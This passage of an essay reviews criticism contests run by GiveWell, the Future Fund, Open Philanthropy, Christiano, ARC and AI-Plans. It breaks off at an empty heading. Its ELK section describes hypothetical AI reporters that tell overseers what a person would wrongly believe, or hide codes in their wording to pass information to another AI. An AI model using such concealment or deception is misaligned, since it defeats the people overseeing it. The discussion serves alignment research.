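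Haber's entry explained how ignoring uncertainty can waste money even for a funder who doesn't mind risk. Suppose a funder knows that programme A delivers 10x. Programme B delivers 8x, but noisy evidence makes the funder's estimate equally likely to be 5x or 11x. A funder who picks the higher estimate will choose B half the time, expecting 11x and getting 8x. On average it gets 9x instead of the 10x it would get by always choosing A. Statisticians call this the optimizer's curse. Haber proposed simulating the uncertainty and ranking programmes by a cautious figure, such as the 20th percentile, which the true value has an 80% chance of exceeding.

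Simulation also has problems, as one reader of GiveWell's blog showed with the example of text messages that remind parents about vaccination. Suppose a message does $2 of good and costs between almost nothing and $1. Dividing $2 by 55 cents, the average of 10 cents and $1, gives a ratio of 3.6. Averaging the ratios at 10 cents and at $1 gives 11. A simulation in which every cost between a tenth of a cent and $1 is equally likely gives 13.8. The reader trusted none of these answers, and thought a simple comparison of two scenarios showed most clearly that somebody should find out the cost.

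In December 2023 GiveWell announced that the contest had changed its position on handling uncertainty in its cost-effectiveness models. *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models* said GiveWell would routinely publish 25th and 75th percentile values for key inputs and run simple simulations for some programmes, including its top charities. In an example for malaria nets in Uganda, the best guess for cost-effectiveness was 18x, with a range of 7x to 27x. GiveWell thanked Bates, Haber and three other entrants by name.

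GiveWell rejected Haber's rule of ranking programmes by the 20th percentile. It argued that it already adjusted doubtful evidence downwards before putting it into the model, as with the 87% cut to the deworming result, so the rule would penalise the same uncertainty twice. This is a good objection if those adjustments are about right, but GiveWell admitted that it can't check most of them because nobody observes the true effect.

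While testing Haber's argument against its own work to prepare its answer, GiveWell found places where it had made no such adjustment. Its estimates of how much mosquitoes' resistance to insecticide weakened the nets came from very noisy tests, and implied a 59% loss of effectiveness in Chad but 14% in neighbouring Nigeria. GiveWell thought most of the difference was probably noise and that it might have directed too little money to Chad. It said it would correct these figures. Another calculation implied that rotavirus, which a vaccine can prevent, caused 36% of young children's deaths from diarrhoea in one Nigerian state but only 2% in Bihar, India.

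Most of the ideas were old, however. In *Use distributions to more parsimoniously estimate impact*, another entry to GiveWell's contest, Sempere (2022) said that people had been pointing out the problem for a while and listed earlier examples. GiveWell itself had published an analysis of how sensitive its results were to particular inputs. It had also considered replacing its best guesses with ranges, but decided the benefit didn't justify the time and complexity. Through the contest, GiveWell received several versions of the same complaint at once, in entries it had promised to read, and this seems to have been enough to reverse that decision.

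The reversal may not have changed many grants. GiveWell still planned to rank programmes by its best guesses, so it expected no large shifts in funding. By the end of 2023 it had begun adding ranges to some reports, and it intended to add them to its revised models of the top charities before publishing the models. It is unclear how fully it has done so since.

### The other 2022 critiques

There is much less evidence of what changed in response to the winners of the 2022 contest who criticised something other than GiveWell's numbers. The bug tracker that Gavin Leech and others planned would have helped to trace those changes. Leech posted a short preview of it when he wrote about the contest, but there is no sign of a finished version.

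The judges encouraged Nuño Sempere to report back on his private critique within 12 months. That period ended around October 2023, and neither a report nor the critique seems to be public. The organisation may have satisfied him, he may have reported privately, or he may have dropped the matter. The judges could have avoided this ambiguity by asking for one public sentence at the end of the year on whether the organisation had dealt with the main claims.

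Elizabeth Van Nostrand arranged tests to see whether vegans in the movement had nutritional deficiencies, because her essay on vegan nutrition lacked that evidence. In an early update, she said five people had ordered tests and two had results, but only one of those two was vegan. That person had thought carefully about diet and supplements but was short of one nutrient they had overlooked. Each test cost $613 and her budget had run out, so she invited others to pay for their own and share the data.

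Data from one vegan can't show how common deficiencies are, and Van Nostrand said she would have no real results until people had taken supplements and been retested. Even a clear result would have been about vegans' health rather than how organisations behaved. There is no clear evidence that her essay led any organisation to change what it said about diet or the food it served.

No specific decision by CEA can be traced to the anonymous critique of its community building, although some CEA staff were among the judges. FTX went bankrupt soon afterwards, which gave the whole movement urgent reasons to reconsider how it recruited people and whom it trusted. If CEA later did something the critique had recommended, an outsider would struggle to tell whether the cause was the critique, the bankruptcy or an existing plan.

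### Why narrow criticism leaves a trail

GiveWell's estimate for deworming changed after the critique, and a named researcher explained the difference. Hardly any other target of the 2022 contest had a comparable record. An essay on arms races might persuade an AI researcher not to call for a crash programme, and nobody else would know. The visible effects of criticism are therefore a biased sample that favours critics who dispute published numbers.

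The two GiveWell changes that were easiest to trace were expected to be fairly small, at 10% for deworming and 5% to 10% for one water programme. Michael Plant's broader argument for measuring self-reported wellbeing could have mattered far more if GiveWell had accepted it. GiveWell worked on that question outside the contest. In September 2022 it was late with reports explaining why it was less optimistic than Plant about such measures, and he had commented on the drafts. GiveWell did consider this foundational criticism, but doing so took longer than a contest, and there was no obvious point at which an outsider could say that the criticism had succeeded or failed.

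Some of the gaps would be easy to fill. The nine winning critiques of particular organisations in the 2022 contest covered only five organisations. Someone could ask each one what it had changed, whether it had already planned the change and what it had decided against. The answers would be partly self-serving, but GiveWell's account of the malaria correction shows that an organisation will sometimes say its critics were not the reason for a change.

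## Funders' prizes for challenges to their views on AI

Someone who thinks a funder is wrong about AI usually has to change the funder's general judgement about events that may be decades away, whereas GiveWell's critics could point to a cell in a spreadsheet. In September 2022 the Future Fund tried to make its judgements easier to challenge by publishing them as probabilities and offering prizes for arguments that changed them.

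### The Future Fund's offer

The probabilities were Beckstead's own, and he described them as betting odds he considered fair. He defined the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the point at which AI had transformed the economy as much as it would if computers could do anybody's job for $25 an hour or less. Entrants had three months to submit their work.

| Claim | Beckstead's probability | $500,000 for moving it to | $1.5 million for moving it |
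|---|---|---|---|
| If AGI arrives by 2070, humanity loses control of it and goes extinct or loses most of its potential | 15% | 7% or 35% | below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI arrives by 2043 | 20% | 10% or 45% | below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI arrives by 2100 | 60% | 30% | no prize |

The fund also offered $200,000 for an analysis that became the standard reference on one of these questions, or the standard critique of the fund's position, even if it didn't change the fund's probabilities. It promised at least $195,000 to the six most useful entries if nobody won a larger prize.

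The outside jury consisted of superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting shorter-term events. If they thought the fund had wrongly denied an entrant one of the largest prizes, the fund promised to pay that entrant at least $200,000. An entrant who persuaded only the jury might therefore get less than half of what they would have received by persuading Beckstead.

After FTX went bankrupt and the fund's staff resigned, Beckstead wrote that payment was very unlikely. In *Will AI Worldview Prize Funding Be Replaced*, one entrant said they had spent a couple of weeks on research and planned to spend five more. Another replied that winning one of the $1.5 million prizes had never seemed likely, and that the smaller prizes were the realistic incentive.

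Arithmetic supports this for one of those prizes. If Beckstead had thought there was more than a 20% chance that his estimate would rise from 15% to 75%, the average of his possible future estimates would have been above 15%, and he should have raised his current one already. To be consistent, he had to put the chance of anyone winning $1.5 million by raising his estimate that far at 20% or less, and the chance for any particular entrant much lower. This limit doesn't apply to a fall below 3%, which he could consistently have thought more likely.

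On 21 November, Schukraft (2022), in *Pre-Announcing the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, promised a new, smaller contest so that entrants' work would not go to waste. One entrant, porby, commented that he would almost certainly not have written his essay without a financial incentive, and that he would otherwise have spent the week on work unrelated to AI. The fund's original offer therefore produced at least some extra criticism, though the fund never paid for it.

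### Why pay for a change in probability

Beckstead's table showed critics what the funder believed and how wrong it would have to be before it acted differently, which a prize for the best essay doesn't do. He chose large shifts because they would have clearer consequences for the fund's grants and be easier to recognise. Readers can disagree about whether an essay is brilliant, but they can see that a funder has changed its mind if it publishes an estimate of 15% and later one of 6%.

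There is also an economic argument for ignoring small shifts, which one commenter made in reply to a proposal to pay in proportion to how far an essay moved the fund. Suppose a funder thinks AGI is equally likely to come early or late, and splits its budget equally between preparing for each. If an essay raises the funder's probability for one of them to 51%, the funder moves 1% of its budget to a use that is only slightly better. If an essay raises it to 60%, the funder moves ten times as much money, and the average improvement per dollar is ten times as large. The bigger shift is therefore worth about 100 times as much, assuming the usual diminishing returns to spending.

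But thresholds reward selective reporting. A researcher might find one fact that would lower Beckstead's 15% to 6% and another that would bring it back up to 10%. The researcher might win the $500,000 prize by publishing only the first fact, but would miss it by publishing both. Porby had noticed a similar temptation in another recent prize, where withholding information would have made his entry look more novel, but he posted the information anyway.

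The thresholds also gave a writer with equally good material on both sides a better chance of winning by arguing that AI was safe. Lowering someone's probability of catastrophe from 15% to 7% takes evidence about 2.3 times as likely if the catastrophe isn't coming as if it is. Raising it from 15% to 35% takes evidence about three times as likely if the catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. For the $1.5 million prizes, the ratios are 5.7 for lowering the probability and 17 for raising it.

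One commenter had begun an essay arguing that the risk was higher than Beckstead's published number, but didn't know which of his beliefs to dispute, because the number didn't reveal his reasons and they had probably both read the same arguments. Beckstead referred him to an analysis by Joe Carlsmith that divides the risk into separate premises, each with its own probability, and said that large changes to those probabilities would change his view. Another commenter thought experts who found the subject silly would want evidence that the fund had ever changed its mind. Economists had already reviewed some of the reports Beckstead relied on, and one had put the probability of explosive growth at roughly zero, apparently with little effect on Beckstead's views.

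Some important arguments could not win a large prize, however persuasive. For example, a critic might have shown that the risk was 15% but that preventing it would cost ten times as much as the fund supposed. That would make work on AI safety about a tenth as cost-effective without changing any number in the table. Beckstead confirmed that the main prizes excluded such arguments and said he had wanted to start with something the fund could communicate and judge cleanly.

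The most basic difficulty is that a mistaken essay would have earned as much as a correct one if it was equally persuasive. Outside events can also change a funder's probabilities. ChatGPT came out about three weeks before the original deadline, and if Beckstead had then raised his 20% probability of AGI by 2043, he would have had to decide how much of the increase to credit to an essay and how much to the news.

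### Open Philanthropy's contest

Open Philanthropy kept two of the questions. *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft and Favaloro, 2023) required each essay to address either the probability of AGI by 2043 or the probability of an existential catastrophe from loss of control if AGI arrives by 2070. The contest offered two prizes each of $50,000, $37,500 and $25,000, and winning did not require a shift in probability.

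The judges were Open Philanthropy staff, some of whom worked on global health. The organisers withheld the judges' names so that entrants couldn't aim at one person's beliefs, but published the range of their estimates: about 10% to 45% for AGI by 2043, and about 5% to 50% for catastrophe. After a first round to remove entries not made in good faith, the judges would choose at least 24 finalists and then the winners. Two-thirds of the score was for considerations that changed a judge's beliefs, and one-third was for clarifying concepts.

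The range of the Open Philanthropy judges' estimates for AGI by 2043 happens to match the Future Fund's two $500,000 thresholds. Beckstead would have paid that much for an argument that moved him to an estimate some of those judges already held. Because the judges' estimates varied so much, a convincing argument for 25% would have raised one judge's estimate and lowered another's, so the judges could have learned a lot while their average hardly moved.

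David Thorstad, who had won a prize in the 2022 criticism contest, asked for a broader judging panel. He said that foundations usually put only one or two of their own people on a scientific prize panel and fill the other seats with outside experts. He expected judges from a like-minded group to reinforce its views. Schukraft shared the worry about groupthink and admitted that Open Philanthropy's staff might miss an excellent point from an unfamiliar intellectual tradition, but he thought outsiders would struggle to say what had changed the organisation's thinking.

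Only Open Philanthropy's staff could report whether they had changed their minds, but they were poorly placed to judge whether they should have. The Future Fund's plan for a second jury would have helped with that judgment, but Open Philanthropy did not adopt it.

Schukraft announced the winners on 29 September 2023. Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow shared one of the $50,000 first prizes, and Quintin Pope won the other. The separate $75,000 award went to the Forecasting Research Institute for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held in 2022. Open Philanthropy had not funded the tournament, but two months after it ended, the funder recommended $6.3 million in grants to the institute over three years. The announcement remains on the funder's website, with a note that it predates the change of name to Coefficient Giving.

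### What interest rates imply about AI

Halperin and his co-authors argued that if investors expected AI to transform the world soon, long-term interest rates would be much higher. People who expect to be far richer in 20 years have less reason to save now, and so do people who expect to be dead. In either case fewer people lend, and borrowers have to pay more. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish expressed this with a standard equation:

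r = ρ + σg

Here r is the real (after-inflation) interest rate and g is the economic growth rate. The term ρ measures how heavily people discount the future, including because they might die, and σ measures how much they want to even out their spending over time. If ρ is 1% and σ is 1, growth of 2% gives a real rate of 3%, and growth of 30% gives a real rate of 31%.

At the end of 2022 the real rate on 30-year US government bonds was 1.6%. The paper uses a simple model to estimate what it should have been. In the model, AI might arrive in any year, and when it did, there was an 85% chance that growth would jump to 30% a year and a 15% chance, Beckstead's figure, that everyone would die. The table shows how much various forecasts would add to the 30-year rate.

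| Chance of transformative AI | Addition to the 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 percentage points |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 points |
| 45% by 2043 | about 3 points |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 points |
| 50% by 2027 | 13 points |

"AGI and the EMH" concluded that either transformative AI was probably decades away or the bond market was badly mispriced. If it was mispriced, anyone who knew this could borrow cheaply or bet on rates rising. The paper estimated that a rise of three percentage points would reduce the value of US government bonds by at least $1 trillion.

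This is good evidence that investors in 2022 gave little weight to AI transforming the world within ten years. It is much weaker evidence against Beckstead's own estimate of a 20% chance by 2043. Even without AI, the model predicted a real interest rate of 2.8%, which was 1.2 points too high. Real rates had also risen by about two points during 2022, which the authors attributed mainly to inflation, the war in Ukraine and central banks. Errors and movements of that size could easily hide an effect of 1.1 points.

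The main reply accepts that rates were low but denies that clever investors would have corrected them. According to *No, the EMH does not imply that markets have long AGI*, a bet on short timelines ties up your money until you are dead or so rich that the winnings hardly matter. (The EMH, or efficient market hypothesis, says that prices reflect all public information.) An investor who expects AI soon would do better to spend more now, and no individual can spend enough to move a country's interest rates. A commenter on *Against using stock prices to forecast AI timelines*, an appendix to the essay, made the related point that no analyst is paid to find out whether the chance of the world ending is 1% or 10%.

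The essay partly anticipated this. An investor can profit if other investors notice what is coming a few years before it arrives, so the bet fails mainly if the change is very sudden. But someone who isn't sure that others will notice in time has less reason to bet, so low rates are less informative than the essay claimed. Matthew Barnett added that good news about AI might even lower rates, for example if people save more because they expect to live longer.

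Other readers wondered why the judges had learned anything from it. Daniel Eth thought markets obviously weren't expecting AGI, since financial analysts hardly ever mentioned it. Barnett agreed with the conclusion but thought it was useful to test a seemingly obvious belief against precise predictions.

The authors turned the essay into an academic paper in November 2023. Halperin, by then an economics professor, was still exploring the gap between AI's strong test results and its limited economic effects in the Future of Life Institute's *What Markets Tell Us About AI Timelines (with Basil Halperin)* (2025). By October 2026 AI systems had improved greatly, but no economy was growing at close to 30% a year. That is what one would expect if bond investors had been roughly right so far, but also if the transformation were ten years away.

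### Whether evolution predicts a sudden loss of alignment

The "sharp left turn" is a hypothetical moment when an AI system quickly becomes capable in many areas at once while the methods that kept it aligned stop working. People who expect one often compare AI training to human evolution. Natural selection produced brains that aided survival and reproduction. Humans then developed science and cities within a tiny fraction of evolutionary history and began using their abilities for purposes such as contraception.

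In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope (2023) argued that this happened for a reason that doesn't apply to AI. In his account, everything an animal learns during its life is lost when it dies. If a brain makes two small updates a second for 20 years, it makes about 1.2 billion updates in the time evolution takes to make one. Human culture let people pass on some of what they learned. Even if only one part in 10,000 survived, culture would accumulate information about 100,000 times as fast as evolution.

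AI developers could not make a comparable gain by preserving wasted learning, because they already put most of their computing power into training one large model rather than training billions of small ones and deleting them. To repeat what happened with humans, Pope wrote, they would have to create an inner learning process with no reference to human values, give it about a billion times the resources of the process supervising it, and let it run unchecked.

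He accepted that AI could still improve very quickly, either by doing AI research or by gathering its own training data. But he thought developers could study both in advance. He listed eight alignment techniques and 11 recent advances in capability, and expected none of the 88 combinations to fail catastrophically. Researchers could test any pair. He was more worried about systems that choose their own training data, since this could gradually move them away from human values.

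Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* (2023) that if humans had taken millions of years to build civilisation and had remained devoted to having as many descendants as possible, we would surely find that reassuring about AI. He concluded that what actually happened must be at least somewhat worrying.

This is correct as a point about evidence, but it doesn't establish how worried we should be. If Pope's explanation is complete and AI lacks the crucial ingredient, very little of the worry should remain. The weak point is that his explanation may be incomplete. Many animals pass on some of what they learn, as when the young copy their parents, so the bottleneck he described was never absolute. Something else, such as language, may have set off the change, and if nobody knows what it was, it is harder to rule out a counterpart in AI.

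Mowshowitz's better objection was that Pope's exceptions resemble the human case. He argued that AI systems that improve other AI systems are much like people who work out how to teach other people. If many copies of these systems did the work of human researchers faster, progress could accelerate within a few years, which he considered sharp enough. He also thought that tests on existing models couldn't show whether alignment techniques would keep working in far more capable ones, because the argument had always been that the techniques would fail later.

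Developers have since begun training models to reason at length before answering, which looks a little more like a lifetime of learning inside a slower process. The likeness is limited because the model isn't reset after each problem and developers can train on the reasoning as well as the answer. By 2026, AI companies had also begun to automate parts of their own research, so one of Pope's two routes to rapid progress is no longer hypothetical. Researchers can now measure how well alignment techniques hold up as that automation proceeds, and those measurements should count for much more than either side's interpretation of prehistory.

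### Which way the winners argued

Pope argued that the funder was too worried about AI, and the argument by Halperin and his co-authors implies the same if the bond market is a reliable guide. In two other winning essays, David Wheaton put the chance of deceptive alignment, in which a model hides its real aims during training, below 1% by default, and Michael Cohen argued that AI trained to imitate people is probably safe. Alex Bates, who had won money in three of these contests, combined survey answers by a method that gave a lower risk than the 9.7% from a simple average. Zach Freitas-Groff estimated the risk from the record of comparable events. Schukraft confirmed that the winners were more sceptical of AI risk than Open Philanthropy was, and said this was unsurprising in a contest for the best challenges to its views.

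Open Philanthropy was spending heavily on AI safety, yet it gave all six prizes to people who implied that the problem was smaller or further off than it thought. This counts against the simplest suspicion about funders' prizes, that judges pay people to agree with them. But an essay arguing for an 80% chance of catastrophe would also have challenged the panel, whose highest estimate was about 50%, and no such essay won. If good entries had been equally divided between more and less worry, the chance of all six winners being on the same side would have been about 3%. If three-quarters of the good entries were sceptical, the chance of six sceptical winners would have been 18%. Without a count of the losing entries on each side, outsiders can't tell whether the judges favoured reassuring arguments.

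The winners used economic models, base rates, surveys and technical arguments about machine learning, all familiar to Open Philanthropy's staff. The questions required entrants to reason towards a probability, so critics who thought such probabilities meaningless had nothing to enter. The contest therefore shows that the judges would reward an unwelcome conclusion reached by methods they were comfortable with, but not how they would have treated a foundational critique.

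### Whether the funder changed its mind

Chris Leong asked how much Open Philanthropy's views had changed. Schukraft replied that Open Philanthropy had no single view, and that even among the judges he wouldn't interpret the winners as "collectively moving our views a ton". This is a modest result for a contest that gave two-thirds of the marks for changing beliefs. The winners may have scored well on clarity instead, or the essays may have moved individual judges in opposite directions. Another reader, Shay Ben Moshe, asked whether any panelist had changed an estimate or identified a new point of disagreement, but nobody answered in the thread.

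The announcement warned that the judges did not endorse every argument in the winning essays. They found some parts much more compelling than others, and sometimes rewarded a clear case for a conclusion they rejected. The announcement also said that a different panel could reasonably have chosen other winners. Zach Stein-Perlman still worried that people would defer to Open Philanthropy's choices and add weak essays to reading lists.

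Mowshowitz complained that these caveats meant readers could not tell which points had persuaded the judges, which had only clarified a disagreement and which the judges had rejected. He expected this to waste most of the entrants' and judges' effort. GiveWell had shown with deworming that a funder can publish the old figure, the new one and the reason for the difference. Open Philanthropy had collected its judges' estimates before the contest. It could have asked for them again afterwards and published both sets without names, along with a sentence from each judge on the argument that had mattered most.

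Mowshowitz had already rebutted the essay on interest rates. After publishing his reply to Pope, he asked Open Philanthropy whether it had been useful, and said he did not expect to review the other four essays unless the feedback was surprisingly good.

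## Prizes for finding problems in alignment proposals

An alignment proposal is easier to attack than a funder's probability estimate because it states what developers should do, so a critic can imagine them doing it and describe what goes wrong. Christiano paid people who attacked his own plan. ARC mostly paid people who proposed plans for ARC to attack, and AI-Plans paid for short assessments of plans that others had published.

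### Christiano's offer

Christiano's plan, iterated amplification, starts with a person and a weak AI assistant. When a question is too hard for either, such as whether a new drug is safe, the person splits it into smaller questions, gives these to many copies of the assistant and combines the answers. Christiano calls this step amplification because the person and the copies can do more together than one assistant can. Developers then train a new assistant to give the combined answer directly, and the person repeats the process with copies of the new one. After enough rounds, the assistant might be far more capable than the person. But the people training it would have had help from assistants nearly as capable, so they might still notice if it was going wrong.

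In 2018 Christiano already knew that the plan had many possible problems and missing pieces. Hearing about one more would not have told him whether to give up. He was most interested in critics who took a problem, considered the plausible ways of fixing it, and showed that the natural fixes systematically failed. An ordinary flaw is one case in which the plan fails. The decisive kind makes a much stronger claim:

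For every repair R, there is a case in which the plan fails even with R added.

His own first example had this form. Some important parts of human thinking might be too big for an assistant to learn safely from a person, and also impossible to split safely into smaller parts. A critic would need to show both problems, because Christiano could answer either one alone. If the thinking couldn't be split safely, he could reply that the assistant should learn it whole, and if learning it whole were unsafe, he could reply that the person should split it.

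Critics had to be thorough about possible repairs, though they couldn't check every one, since nobody has thought of them all. Christiano said he hoped to understand the difficulties slightly better, and wasn't running the contest so that he could call his plan promising if nobody proved it doomed. He also let critics use far-fetched cases without showing that a failure was likely, because he wanted a plan that would work even under extremely pessimistic assumptions.

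He divided the $10,000 among three people. Wei Dai won $5,000 for a post, and the discussion around it, on the difficulty of learning corrigibility in small pieces. Corrigibility is roughly an AI's willingness to keep people informed and let them correct it. Small pieces might be a problem if, for example, someone wants a speech that will deceive voters and the system splits the job into a hundred questions about wording and audiences. Each question looks harmless, so an assistant trained only on such questions may never learn to object to the speech.

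Eric Langlois won $3,000 for one point in a comment, an intuition about why security amplification is probably harder than it seems. Security amplification means combining assistants that an attacker can occasionally fool into a system that is much harder to fool. A simple calculation also suggests that this is difficult. Suppose one input in 10,000 fools an assistant, answering a question takes 1,000 copies, and a single failure ruins the answer. If the failures are independent, the system goes wrong about 9.5% of the time, far more often than one assistant alone, so it has to contain failures well just to match a single assistant.

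The user William_S won the other $2,000 for clearly explaining a design constraint that would make people less optimistic about the plan. Christiano considered this a clarification rather than a new observation.

Christiano said the contest helped clarify his thinking and showed him where he could explain his research better. He didn't say that it had changed his confidence in the plan, or that any of the three winners had found a dealbreaker. He had published a list of six possible obstacles with the offer, and it included the subjects of Dai's and Langlois's contributions. The money therefore went mainly to people who developed or explained worries he already had. Paying for this was reasonable, because naming an obstacle is much easier than showing that nobody can get around it.

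Whether an objection is fatal also depends on how much the plan is supposed to achieve, since a method that fails as a complete solution could still be useful for years. A commenter on *[Linkpost] Introducing Superalignment*, a later forum post about OpenAI's alignment research, thought there had never been good reason to expect iterated amplification and similar methods to keep working indefinitely, but didn't expect one well-known objection to them to be a big obstacle for a while in tasks like alignment research.

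### The diamond in the vault

Christiano later founded ARC, whose report on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) describes a hypothetical AI that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the AI, the predictor, predicts what the vault's camera will show if the AI takes certain actions. Another part, the reporter, reads the predictor's internal state and answers people's questions, such as whether the diamond is still there. Developers train the reporter on cases where people are confident of the answer.

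Two different reporters could perform perfectly in training. The "direct translator" answers from the predictor's latent knowledge, while the "human simulator" gives the answer that a person watching the video would believe. Their answers differ only when the person would be wrong, such as when a thief has put a picture of the diamond in front of the camera. Developers can't just add such cases to the training data, because people can't recognise the worst ones.

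ARC told entrants to assume that training would not produce the direct translator just by favouring simpler and faster programs, as it often does. The predictor might understand the world in terms so unlike ours that translating them would take an enormous amount of computation, while guessing what a person would believe would take little. ARC said such situations might or might not arise in practice, but it wanted a method that would work even if they did.

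### How one idea fared

ARC described its research as a game between a builder, who proposes a training strategy, and a breaker, who describes a possible world in which the strategy fails. The breaker's general method is to look at what the training rewards, imagine a model that aims for exactly that, and ask whether the model would be honest.

One family of entries proposed rewarding reporters whose answers vary when the predictor's internal state varies. A real diamond and a good picture of one look the same on camera, so the human simulator gives the same answer in both situations, while the direct translator gives different ones.

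The breaker replies with a reporter that uses the predictor's internal state only as a source of randomness. It randomly picks one of the situations that a person would consider consistent with the video, and answers as if that situation were real. Its answers vary as much as the developers could want but contain no information about the diamond.

A builder can respond by rewarding useful answers instead of varied ones. Developers would train a second AI to reconstruct the predictor's internal state from the reporter's answers, and reward the reporter when the second AI succeeded. Random answers would then help much less.

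But the reporter could hide a code in its wording. "The diamond is on the pedestal" and "On the pedestal is the diamond" mean the same thing, so choosing between them can send the second AI one bit of information. Twenty such choices can distinguish about a million internal states, even if every answer is what a mistaken person would believe.

The builder can try to stop this by requiring the reporter's answers to be short and consistent with each other. The breaker then has to find something that the video doesn't settle. The reporter might put its code into claims about the far side of the moon, which nobody in the vault can check. Developers could ban irrelevant subjects, but if tampering is possible, the video also can't settle many relevant facts, including whether anyone has tampered with the camera. The reporter could use its answer to that question as part of the code.

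The Alignment Research Center (ARC) based its prizes on how much the breaker had to assume to defeat a proposal. ARC believed that a reporter could essentially always hide information in its wording, so proposals that failed for this reason earned only an honourable mention. To defeat improved versions of these proposals, ARC had to assume that the reporter could efficiently hide a code inside a consistent, believable story. ARC considered this a substantial extra assumption, so it awarded the improved versions prizes.

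ARC sorted about 90% of the submissions into families like this one. The table gives three others.

| Proposal | Why it might favour honesty | What breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Penalise a reporter whose answers change a lot when the predictor's state changes a little | If a thief raises a screen faster and faster, the human simulator suddenly changes its answer once the camera misses the movement | The predictor might store its knowledge as sentences, where adding the word "not" is a small change to the text but reverses the meaning |
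| Reject any reporter that developers could easily adapt to predict human beliefs | A human simulator must already contain a model of what people believe | Training might produce a scrambled human simulator that nobody can adapt |
| Start with a simple predictor and an honest reporter, then improve both in small steps | Each small update should be easier to make honestly than dishonestly | The predictor might acquire a completely new way of predicting, which a human simulator could handle more simply than a new translator |

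These counterexamples rule out a strategy only if it is supposed to work in every case. A developer who wanted a method that usually works could reasonably keep using one of these ideas until there was evidence that real models behave like ARC's hypothetical ones.

They also require an exact description of the strategy. One entrant had proposed training a model in reverse, to predict the internal state z from a question Q and an answer A. To answer a question, the system would try each possible answer and choose the one with the highest value of

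P(A | Q) × P(z | Q, A)

The first term is how likely the answer was beforehand, and the second is how well it explains the predictor's actual state. The entrant complained that ARC's counterexample about random answers didn't apply. ARC's representative replied that ARC had put the proposal in the family that fails because of hidden codes. The entrant answered that this model's objective was to match the true distribution of states, so it would gain nothing from a code. The representative then admitted misremembering the proposal and described a new way it might fail. The entrant rewrote the method more precisely and rejected that objection too, but the representative still thought important details were missing. Even in this unusually formal contest, the two sides could disagree about whether a counterexample had worked.

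### Whom ARC paid

Of the 197 proposals, 32 won prizes of $5,000 to $20,000, averaging about $7,800, and 24 earned honourable mentions of $1,000. ARC had offered up to $50,000 for a proposal it hadn't considered that was either promising enough or took a new idea to break, but nobody won that much. The largest award in the first round was $20,000, to Sam Marks. ARC would also have given $15,000 to Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell and Open Philanthropy, but he was ineligible because he was on ARC's board.

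ARC mostly paid people for proposing solutions, but people could also earn money for finding problems, because the rules promised intermediate prizes for proposals that came with novel counterexamples. An entrant could describe a broad approach and then show why nothing of that kind could work. Several submissions contained counterexamples that were new to ARC, so some of the money probably rewarded them, though ARC did not say how much.

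Some useful counterexamples came from outside the contest. Before it began, a researcher named Rohin had privately sent ARC a proposal and a counterexample to it. ARC announced retrospective prizes totalling $11,000 for earlier proposals by David Dalrymple, Ramana Kumar, John Maxwell and Yonadav Shavit. ARC didn't explain why Rohin was not on the list.

Paying builders made sense for ARC because its researchers were already good at breaking proposals. If ARC had offered $5,000 for any counterexample to any strategy, people could have proposed weak strategies and collected the money for breaking them. Paying for proposals that survived every known counterexample gave entrants a reason to look for faults in their own ideas before submitting them.

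The rules also favored early entries. If ARC posted a new counterexample in the comments, later entries had to address it too, so an idea that would have won $5,000 in early January might have won nothing in February. ARC also initially said it might close the contest early. One reader wrote that this made them hesitate to start, because they could only work on it in their spare time over several weeks. ARC acknowledged that its standards had been slightly inconsistent between the two halves of the contest.

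Dividing credit was another difficulty. Dalrymple thought he would have been only half as likely to have his winning idea if he hadn't read an earlier comment by Scott Viteri. He calculated Viteri's share using the Shapley value, a method for dividing a reward among people who produced it together, which averages what each person adds over every order in which they could have joined. Viteri's comment would have added nothing if counted first, and would have raised the chance of the idea from 50% to 100% if counted second. The average was 25%, so Dalrymple asked ARC to give Viteri that share of the prize. Few winners would do this calculation, and contests usually pay only the person who takes the last step.

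ARC was surprised by how many entrants arrived at the same ideas, most of which it had already considered. The organisers of the 2022 effective altruism contest had a similar experience. The repetition disappointed ARC less, because one of its main aims was to help people understand the problem well enough to start contributing. ARC was also hiring at the time. One winner, who had been on LessWrong for about a month, said the award made them want to try harder at ELK.

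The contest did not settle whether ELK is solvable. Each counterexample defeats a strategy or a family of strategies, but proving the problem impossible would require a counterexample to every strategy, much like the standard Christiano had set for his own critics. After the contest, Mark Xu of ARC wrote that he saw perhaps a one-in-three chance of a full solution that worked in the worst case. He said ARC would probably not settle for an easier version of the problem until it found a fundamental reason why the original was impossible. A commenter thought this was a mistake, because training data will always be consistent with more than one model, so any solution must assume something about the model's structure.

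The Alignment Research Center (ARC) later published a paper on the presumption of independence, the habit of treating two things as unrelated until there is a reason to think otherwise. ARC described formalising this as central to its approach to ELK at the time. This work differs from devising another way to train the reporter, but it is unclear whether the contest helped push ARC towards it.

### Critique-a-thons

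AI-Plans offered much smaller prizes for much smaller contributions. Its first "critique-a-thon", in August 2023, had a top prize of $200. It told participants that judges would look for accuracy, precision, clear communication, evidence and novelty. It counted misrepresenting a plan as unfair criticism, and treated vague objections as weaker than ones somebody could assess or refute.

Participants began by listing general ways alignment plans can fail. They then looked for those faults in particular plans and argued in pairs over whether the faults were real. Partners swapped sides the next day, so someone who had lost to a better-informed opponent could use the opponent's arguments and hear the replies to them. About 20 people signed up. According to *Looking for judges for critiques of Alignment Plans*, by AI-Plans founder Kabir Kumar, they wrote more than 40 critiques and refined them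 into 11. Kumar was still looking for judges after the event ended.

Money doesn't seem to have been the main attraction. AI-Plans had not yet raised the first $500 when a commenter on the funding proposal suggested larger prizes. Kumar replied that at least 13 people had already signed up without any prize, and that at some point it might make more sense to pay the researchers who were judging. This was sensible, since a day of an alignment researcher's attention was probably worth more to the participants than another $100 each.

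The September and December events each had a $1,000 prize fund. In December, according to AI-Plans' *Critique-a-Thon of AI Alignment Plans*, $200 of this went to the people who posted the most critiques, not counting any that voters had scored negatively. This rewarded people for finding many faults quickly, whereas Christiano had wanted someone to pursue a single fault until every natural repair had failed. The other $800 was for critiques that participants had debated and written up.

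### Five judges, one critique

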